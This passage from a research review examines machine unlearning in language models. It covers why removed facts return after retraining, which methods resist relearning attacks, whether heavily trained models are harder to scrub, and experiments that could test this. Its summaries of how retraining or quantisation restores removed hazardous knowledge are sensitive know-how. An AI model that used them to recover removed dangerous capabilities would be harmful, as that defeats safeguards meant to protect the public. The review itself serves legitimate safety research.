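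To keep unlearned facts from returning, Yoon and colleagues reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of GA on the reworded questions, retraining no longer restored the names. The model also needed fewer unlearning steps and kept more of its other knowledge, with its average score on the retained authors rising from 0.16 to 0.31. Peleg and colleagues also found that varied questions worked better for the Challenger disaster, although they tested different wordings rather than retraining.

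The effect of form gives no direct reason to expect frequent facts to return faster than rare ones. Oranjestad and Paris are both answers to questions that begin "What is the capital of", so a few ordinary geography questions might bring back both. This effect would favor frequent facts only if more of their wordings had survived unlearning.

### Why lasting removal is difficult

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied when forgetting becomes permanent. They tested a model with 6 billion weights that originally scored 78.9% on the forget set. After a single removal request, retraining for one pass over that set brought accuracy back to about 77% for two of the unlearning methods. This is a worst case because the retraining data contains the forgotten material. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on retained or unrelated text restored the model more slowly.

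Xu and colleagues also submitted as many as 100 removal requests in succession. Some of the resulting models never recovered, but they had also lost the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Lasting forgetting limited to the target was extremely hard to achieve, and Xu and colleagues describe their one example only as "seemingly irreversible".

Experiments with an artificial grammar may explain why. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences built from known rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of those rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret them in the input and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

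The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate:

- time until the model stops using a rule ∝ 1 / learning rate
- time until its internal representation of the rule decays ∝ 1 / (learning rate)²

Halving the learning rate doubles the time needed to suppress the behaviour and quadruples the time the representation takes to decay. According to Luo and colleagues, the two differ because a consistent training signal suppresses the behaviour, whereas the representation decays as random noise from the updates slowly builds up in the weights. Adding a penalty that held the weights near their original values delayed or prevented the decay. They saw a similar separation between behaviour and representation in a bilingual model that they fine-tuned on one language.

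This was ordinary fine-tuning, so the exact relations may not hold for GA or NPO. If they do, the small updates that protect a model's other abilities would also preserve the knowledge developers want to remove.

Whether forgetting looks permanent also depends on the retraining text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model in a small testbed so that it no longer revealed a secret. Training on the secret restored it within one to three steps, whichever part of the model the edit had changed. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same confidence, so the step counts hardly distinguish the edited models from the original. When the training text left out the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 for all 50 steps.

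### Methods designed to prevent relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the return of forgotten facts through the model's activations. For any set of texts, activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in most others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the high-variance directions, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. They derive an approximate rule for each direction:

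share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × retraining steps)

Here c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for one direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change in that direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance has an exponent of −0.03, so retraining reverses only 3%. Many texts share the high-variance directions, so retraining on one group of facts can undo the unlearning of another. This fits the return of Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, and perhaps the effect of sentence form.

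Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes some layers' outputs away from their original values. They also tested CIR, an earlier technique that removes high-variance directions from the updates. The table shows accuracy on a cybersecurity benchmark, where Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 57.6%. The retraining and test questions came from separate parts of the benchmark, as in Deeb and Roger's design.

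| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of lost accuracy recovered | General knowledge (MMLU, originally 65.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 76% | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45% | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45% | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18% | 64.7 |

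The last row shows a large improvement. Accuracy after retraining was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. MCU helped much less without CIR, and retraining still recovered 87% of the lost accuracy with RMU and 82% with MLP Breaking. The 45% for MLP Breaking with CIR slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because that model's accuracy was below the guessing level before retraining and part of the rise only brought it back to that level.

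Another approach is to remove the information from the activations directly. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder at each layer to produce some of the forgotten answers from the model's activations, then tested the decoders on others. For one question about a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder three layers before the output gave the correct answer, 2005. Their method, PARS, trains the model so that such decoders fail.

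One test compared PARS with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, by retraining both models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles. The PARS model then scored 61% lower than the SAM model on word-for-word recall, but only 19% lower on knowledge of the articles. The facts were apparently harder to keep from returning than the exact text.

Among methods without such protection, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that GD, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted relearning better than RMU. This matches Deeb and Roger's results on invented birthdays but not their results on pretrained facts, where GD also did poorly. The ranking may also depend on the test. After RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but not its sentence completions.

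### Models that never learned the facts

A model whose developers removed the unwanted material before pretraining offers the clearest contrast with an unlearned model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents about biology that could have harmful uses, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. On unrelated subjects, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

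O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens about the missing subject. This was a harder test than Deeb and Roger's because the text could teach the subject directly. The models still showed substantial resistance when the test ended after 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much training they would need to learn the subject. In earlier research, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

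Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid Circuit-Breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's activations on unwanted text, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject. The filtered models had little knowledge to recover, whereas a model that still holds the knowledge may only need a change in how it responds.

The filtered models could still use information about the subject when it appeared in the prompt, and developers must choose what to filter before pretraining starts. The experiment reduced exposure to a whole subject from its normal level to almost nothing, so it cannot show whether a fact seen a thousand times returns faster than one seen ten times.

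### Do frequent facts return faster?

No published study appears to have compared how readily models relearn pretrained facts that differ in exposure count or popularity. The nearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who varied how often the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared in lists of names. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair in their tests, then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced "Mark" again.

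| Appearances of the pair | After 7 retraining steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

The trend is steep, but it comes from a single pair of names that the model learned in fine-tuning, and a pair of adjacent words is much simpler than a fact that appears in many wordings. The pairs that appeared more often may also have been closer to returning before retraining began, because pairs with different probabilities can all score zero.

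The claim that frequent facts return faster is less well tested than the claim that they are harder to suppress. Krishnan and colleagues tested suppression with both invented biographies and real facts, and Borisiuk and colleagues' results for the pretrained Llama model also suggest that frequent facts are harder to suppress. The "unintended relearning" that Borisiuk and colleagues reported does not supply the missing evidence about how fast facts return, because it was probably only a change in the form of the answers.

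Frequent facts might return faster than rare ones because more of them survives unlearning, as the completed biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment suggest. But they might return more slowly if they need more unlearning to reach the same low score, because the extra updates could also damage their hidden traces. Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning made relearning harder, and Luo and colleagues found that representations eventually decay.

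The two-answer model of "Paris" and "Lyon" predicts that two facts at the same probability would return at the same rate, however often they appeared in pretraining. If frequent facts did return faster from the same probability, the likely cause would be traces that the unlearning test had missed, such as other wordings or redundant groups of neurons.

Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies would suit an experiment on this question. The details are random, so one person's employer reveals nothing about another's, and the models do not train on the questions about people whose details will later be unlearned. A relearning version could have four steps:

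1. Train models on groups of people whose biographies appear once, ten times or a hundred times. Use identical copies in some models and reworded ones in others, to separate repetition from variety. Train control models without each group.
2. Unlearn one detail, such as the employer, until every group has the same low probability of a correct answer, both on questions and in biography completion.
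3. Retrain each model on that detail for half the people in a group, and test it on the other half after every update.
4. Give the control models the same retraining, and subtract whatever they gain.

Stopping unlearning after the same number of steps for every group would bias the result, because the frequent facts would probably start the relearning test with a higher score. The questions would also need the same form in every group, because form strongly affects relearning. Researchers could also retrain on rare people and test on frequent ones, to see whether frequent facts return more readily even when the retraining text is the same.

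The final score alone could miss a difference in speed. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that adds up the remaining error over the whole of retraining:

delay = sum over all steps of (error at that step − lowest achievable error)

If the lowest achievable error is zero, a model whose error goes from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0 has a delay of 1.2, while one whose error goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0 has a delay of 1.7, although both start and finish at the same error. The delay also rises with the starting error, so it compares frequent and rare facts fairly only if unlearning has first brought both to the same error. Tran and Woo developed the measure mainly for models that classify or generate images, but it could also be calculated for each group of biographies.

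## Whether models trained on more tokens are harder to scrub

Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare facts inside one model. Extending their result to comparisons between models takes four steps: developers train newer models on more tokens, a given fact therefore appears more often in a newer model's training data, the model stores the fact more firmly, and the fact becomes harder to remove. The first step is well documented for open models. The other three depend on assumptions that may fail, and no published study appears to have tested the whole chain.

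### How many tokens newer models see

A common rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is that training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Researchers call training far beyond that ratio overtraining. Developers overtrain on purpose because a small model costs less to run than a large one. The table gives published token totals for three open model families, and the last column divides them by each model's nominal size.

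| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 18 trillion | 2,600 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| OLMo 1B | 2024 | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 4 trillion | 570 |

Meta and Alibaba reported the Llama 2 and Qwen token totals for their own models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly lower figure of 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2.

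Token count and model size are easy to confuse. OLMo 2 7B saw more tokens than OLMo 1B but far fewer per weight. Krishnan and colleagues and the UNLamb study reported trends with model size, but they compared models of different sizes trained on the same text, so their results don't show what happens when one model trains for longer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token totals for their closed flagship models, so outsiders cannot check even the first step of the argument. Testing the whole argument also requires the training text, the number of times the developer repeated each part of it, and the order in which the model saw it. Meta and Alibaba publish totals but not the text, so researchers can run the full test only on OLMo, *Hubble* and a few other fully open projects.

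### From more tokens to more encounters

Suppose a fact appears 10 times in every trillion tokens. It would then appear 20 times in Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens and 360 times in Qwen3's 36 trillion.

| Appearances per trillion tokens | In 2 trillion | In 15 trillion | In 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 150 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 | 36,000 |

The top row may matter most for privacy. If appearances are independent of one another, a fact that appears an average of 0.1 times per trillion tokens has an 82% chance of being absent from 2 trillion tokens but only a 3% chance of being absent from 36 trillion. A larger corpus would then contain many private facts that were missing from an older model's training data, and somebody may later ask a developer to remove them.

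All of this assumes that the rate at which a fact appears stays constant as the corpus grows, which is unlikely. Deduplication lowers the rate more for some facts than for others, because it removes reprints but leaves independent articles about the same event. Wei and colleagues trained the *Hubble* models on DCLM, a web corpus whose makers had removed repeated text and used a model to select pages that improve results on a set of tasks. Such a filter could easily raise the rate of encyclopaedic facts and lower the rate of facts like a birthplace on a family website.

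A model's published token total can be much larger than the amount of distinct text it was trained on, because training can repeat the same corpus. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models built for studying how knowledge forms in pretraining, includes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on six passes through its corpus. Each pass increases the number of times the model sees every fact in the corpus, but adds no new wordings.

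Some developers also have a language model rewrite documents, so the model in training sees each fact more often and in more wordings. Wei and colleagues trained extra *Hubble* models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. At high repetition, the version with 8 billion weights revealed more about a person, when given only the name, if it had been trained on paraphrases. Synthetic rewriting may thus make facts easier to elicit with ordinary questions, even if the model sees them the same number of times.

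The mix of sources changes too. If half of the 34 trillion extra tokens in the example were computer code, mathematics and other text that never mentions the fact, the count would rise from 20 to 190, not 360. If only a fifth of the extra text resembled the original corpus, it would rise to 88. The eighteenfold increase is a reference point and not an estimate for any real fact.

### From more encounters to firmer storage

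Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a text left weaker memories in the longer *Hubble* run. They conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Taken literally, this would refute the third step of the argument, because a fact that appears 10 times per trillion tokens has the same relative frequency in 2 trillion tokens as in 36 trillion, so the longer run would store it no more firmly.

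Their comparison holds a passage's count fixed while the corpus grows, so it shows that extra text weakens the memory of that passage. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that extra copies at a constant rate have no effect. Testing that would require comparing a passage that appears *n* times in the small run with one that appears about five times as often in the large run.

Chang and colleagues inferred a learnability threshold, which gives another reason for doubt. If a fact appears at a constant rate, the gap between encounters is the same however long training runs. A fact that appears too rarely to reach the threshold would therefore be learned hardly better after 360 encounters than after 20, while a fact above the threshold would grow stronger with longer training. Nobody knows where the threshold would lie for a model like Qwen3.

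If the number of copies does matter at a constant rate, its effect should be largest for moderately rare facts. Wei and colleagues scored how well inserted text could be separated from unseen text, where 0.5 is chance. For passages from little-read books in the largest *Hubble* model, the score was 0.54 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.73 after sixteen and almost exactly 1 after sixty-four. Going from four copies to sixty-four therefore raises the score from near chance to near perfect, and another sixteenfold increase could hardly raise it further.

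Most of the facts in unlearning experiments lie well above that range. Even the rarest country-capital pair that Krishnan and colleagues counted, Aruba and Oranjestad, occurs about 17,000 times per trillion tokens of Dolma. A typical low-count book and its author occur together about 48 times per trillion, which would mean about 95 encounters in 2 trillion tokens and 1,700 in 36 trillion. Longer training is unlikely to teach a model anything new about Oranjestad, but it could turn an author the model half knows into one it knows well. Generations of models may therefore differ mostly in how many facts they know well enough to need unlearning.

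### From firmer storage to harder removal

Saturated facts could still become harder to remove, because a model's probability for the right answer can keep rising after its test score stops rising. In the two-answer model of "Paris" and "Lyon", suppose a fact starts at even odds and each encounter supplies one unit of training. The probability of the right answer is 0.947 after 20 encounters and 0.997 after 360. Gradient ascent would take 18 times as long to return the fact to even odds after 360 encounters as after 20.

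That is close to a worst case. An optimiser such as Adam partly compensates for the shrinking gradient, and the log-odds of the two answers, 2.9 and 5.9, differ only by a factor of two. A developer could also raise the learning rate or run more steps, which takes very little compute compared with pretraining. The extra steps would be a serious obstacle only if they also did more damage to other knowledge.

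Comparing frequent and rare facts within one model is a poor guide to whether unlearning does more damage in models trained on more tokens. When a fact is frequent and its neighbouring facts are not, unlearning has to remove a strongly learned fact while preserving weakly learned ones. Longer pretraining strengthens the neighbouring facts too. In Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a rough small-scale analogue, extra wordings and exposure made the target facts harder to remove cleanly only when the retained facts did not also receive them. If pretraining behaves the same way, selective unlearning need not be harder in a model trained on more of everything.

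That analogy is limited because the extra exposure in Wu and colleagues' experiment came with new wordings and was the same for every fact, whereas web text strengthens some facts much more than others. But it does show that even if frequent facts are harder to remove, longer-trained models are not necessarily harder to scrub.

### Overtrained models are easier to disturb

Other research suggests that longer training makes a model's knowledge more fragile. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 1B to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was worse, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on a set of science questions, and was about level with the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. They did not see this reversal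 in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, at up to 3 trillion tokens.

Checkpoints from a single run also differ in learning rate, because developers lower it during training. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The longest run for the 30-million-weight model used about 4,300 tokens per weight, close to the ratio for Qwen3 8B. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

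They explain this with a simplified two-layer network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature improves the network but also gives the noise something more to damage. If the network has *d* dimensions and the noise has size γ, learning a further feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise as follows:

change in loss ≥ (2dγ² − σ) × σ

Once a feature's strength σ is smaller than 2dγ², further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse. For example, if 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.3 raises the disturbed network's loss by at least 0.06, although it would have lowered the loss of an undisturbed network.

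Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a similar pattern with quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. They trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of Dolma and measured how much the loss rose after rounding. Their formula fits the results closely:

extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits left per weight. The other letters are positive constants. Because *a* and *b* are similar, the extra loss depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. If both were 0.5, for example, training a model of the same size on 18 times the tokens would multiply the damage by about 4.2. Multiplying the number of weights by 18 as well would leave the damage unchanged. This may be why Springer and colleagues saw no reversal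 in the 7-billion-weight models, which at 3 trillion tokens had been trained on only about 430 tokens per weight.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility mainly to the falling learning rate, so the token count may not be the real cause. They added noise to the weights of successive checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. In two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of the run. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the amount of knowledge lost in later fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

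Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It is also not easy to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' small models, which all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens, though the longer runs also spent more updates at low rates. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some support, finding that models pretrained without decay performed better after fine-tuning. Its overtraining experiment used models with 1 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the number usually recommended for that size. If the learning rate schedule is the main cause, two models trained on the same number of tokens could respond very differently to unlearning.

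### Easier removal or more collateral damage?

This fragility does not show that unlearning is easier, because neither noise nor rounding targets a particular fact. Springer and colleagues measured the loss of general knowledge from pretraining, which counts as collateral damage in unlearning.

Whether overtraining makes unlearning harder depends on how fragile it makes the target knowledge relative to everything else. Suppose an update removes 10% of the target knowledge and 2% of the rest. If overtraining doubles both effects, unlearning takes about half as many steps and does roughly the same damage, and a developer who halved the learning rate would notice little difference. If overtraining instead makes general knowledge more fragile but leaves a frequent, redundantly stored fact as firm as before, removing that fact does more damage to the rest. Neither Springer and colleagues nor Kumar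 and colleagues tested unlearning, so their results are consistent with both cases.

Forgetting that comes from general disruption also tends not to last. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting that occurred while the model's general performance was getting worse, but forgetting without such disruption survived. This protection could collapse after the loss on retained text rose by as little as 0.1%. The paper gives this as the reason Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% loss, recovered nearly everything.

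If a heavily trained model is easier to disrupt, unlearning can change it less before crossing the disruption threshold. The model might look easier to scrub because its answers disappear after a few updates, but the facts might also return sooner. This is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has measured the disruption threshold at different token counts.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* lists quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, among the weight changes that can restore forgotten content. An overtrained model that loses more general ability when quantised could therefore regain unwanted facts at the same time.

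Smaller updates are the usual remedy for this kind of damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights at several learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained at lower rates kept more of their original abilities, and their internal representations changed less. The smaller change in representations is a drawback for unlearning, because small updates may also leave the unwanted knowledge in place, as Luo and colleagues' results suggested.

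### The nearest existing tests

A direct test would apply one unlearning method to successive checkpoints of one language model, for facts with known exposure counts. The nearest published experiment mainly concerns image classifiers. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) uses grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and starts to do well on new ones only after much further training. The paper applies the same unlearning methods to a checkpoint from before this improvement and one from after it, around step 500,000. The table shows accuracy for one network when 15% of the images in two of its ten classes were removed. SCRUB trains the model to match its original outputs on the retained images and to differ from them on the images to be forgotten.

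| Method | Checkpoint | Images to forget | Images to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Early | 86.3 → 75.6 | 79.3 → 75.2 |
| | Late | 100 → 70.9 | 100 → 81.0 |
| SCRUB | Early | 86.3 → 85.4 | 79.3 → 78.5 |
| | Late | 100 → 79.5 | 100 → 89.7 |

The late checkpoint classified the images to be forgotten perfectly before unlearning, yet it ended with lower accuracy on them and higher accuracy on the retained images than the early checkpoint did. Liang and Li conclude that the late checkpoint had less collateral damage. This holds for final accuracy but not for the drop in accuracy, since gradient ascent lowered the late checkpoint's accuracy on the retained images by 19 points and the early one's by only 4. The late checkpoint did separate the two groups better internally, with a similarity between their updates of 0.426, compared with 0.999 in the early checkpoint.

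Before the jump, longer training made the images steadily harder to forget. It is unclear which part of this training resembles language-model pretraining. Liang and Li trained their networks repeatedly on a small set of images, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. There is no sign that training on 36 trillion tokens produces a comparable jump, and Liang and Li couldn't produce grokking across the whole model in an experiment with the language model Phi-1.5.

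Instead, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU for 100 passes and compared questions the model had learned well by pass 20 with questions it learned later. After gradient ascent on 50 questions, extraction strength was 0.344 for the early-learned group and 0.518 for the late-learned group, so the facts the model learned first were easier to remove. The model saw all the questions equally often, and both groups come from the same finished model. The early group may simply have had more predictable answers. Even so, the result is evidence against a general rule that better-learned facts are harder to unlearn.

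*LMEnt* comes closer in design because it combines checkpoints, saved every 100,000 steps, with counts of how often each subject and answer occur together. But it tests whether a statement in the prompt can override what the model learned, not whether unlearning can remove it. The override worked best when the subject and original answer had rarely occurred together. At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, it succeeded in 58% to 78% of cases. The same models and counts would suit an unlearning experiment.

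Comparisons across model generations are even less informative. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) applies the same methods to Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, which range from an older small model to one of the most heavily trained open ones. However, the facts come from TOFU, so the models learned them in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Before unlearning, the models scored 0.58, 0.81 and 0.90 on the target facts. They also differ in architecture, size and training text, so any difference in the results would be weak evidence about the effect of token counts.

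Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that such comparisons can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, varying only where in the training order they placed the dataset they would later unlearn, which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. They then applied identical unlearning and measured how far the log probability of the refusals fell. For Llama 8B with gradient ascent, it fell by 14.9 when the models had learned the refusals first, 7.2 when second, 8.2 when third and 2.9 when last. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the refusals were slowest to unlearn when the models had learned them last.

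These models had seen the same data the same number of times, so the order alone changed the result several-fold. Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent makes two such models diverge exponentially with the number of steps. Two generations of a commercial model differ in order, data and schedule, so if the newer one is harder to scrub, its token count is only one of several possible reasons.

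### A test that could settle the question

The *Hubble* models provide most of what a first test needs, including the same inserted passages in both runs and versions trained without insertions. Wei and colleagues tested unlearning only on the longer run and at a single count. Two further comparisons would separate the effect of count from the effect of rate.

| Comparison | 100-billion-token run | 500-billion-token run | Average tokens since the last copy |
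|---|---|---|---|
| Same count | 16 copies | 16 copies | 6 billion and 29 billion |
| Nearly the same rate | 16 copies | 64 copies | 6 billion and 8 billion |

The second comparison matches the argument about newer models, because the count grows with the corpus. It also keeps the time since the model last saw each passage nearly equal, which matters given Yu and colleagues' results. The two sets of passages should be about equally hard to remove if only the rate matters, but the 64-copy passages should be harder if the count matters too. Repeating both comparisons with 1 and 8 billion weights, keeping model size fixed within each comparison, would show whether the number of tokens per weight makes a difference.

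For each run, researchers would unlearn half of the passages at a given count and try to keep the other half. They would use several learning rates, since the same rate could damage one model much more than the other, and stop each time when the probability of the unwanted text fell to the same level. They could then report the number of steps, the damage to the kept passages and to general knowledge, and the speed of relearning. The versions without insertions provide the baseline for relearning because they show what complete removal should look like.

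*Hubble* cannot match the number of tokens per weight in current models, because its most heavily trained version saw only about 500. A second test could use real facts and the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. *Revisiting the Past* used checkpoints at 500 billion, 2.2 trillion, 3.7 trillion and 3.9 trillion tokens to unlearn facts added later, so suitable ones exist. A fact that occurs 48 times per trillion tokens would have appeared about 24 times by the first checkpoint and 185 times by the last. Researchers would need to count how often each fact appears in OLMo 2's training text, in the order the model saw it.

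The checkpoints come from different points in the learning-rate schedule, which could by itself change how fragile they are, according to Rofin and colleagues. To correct for this, researchers could train every checkpoint a little further on the same text before unlearning, lowering the learning rate to zero and leaving out every document that mentions the target facts. This would also separate each checkpoint's last exposure to those facts from the start of unlearning.

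The choice of facts and questions matters as much as the choice of checkpoints. The facts should range from ones the first checkpoint barely knows to ones it already knows well, and the analysis should report these groups separately. Fine-tuning on the facts first would defeat the purpose, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* reports that it also harms general abilities before unlearning begins. The paper also reports that multiple-choice tests overstate how much a model has forgotten, so the questions should be open-ended and asked in several wordings.

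If later checkpoints needed more unlearning steps to reach the same level of forgetting but suffered no more damage, that would suggest they store facts more firmly, and developers could easily run the extra steps. Fewer steps but more damage would more likely mean that later checkpoints are fragile. Both effects could occur in the same model, for instance if well-known facts became more firmly stored while everything around them became easier to disturb, and that kind of model would be the hardest to scrub.
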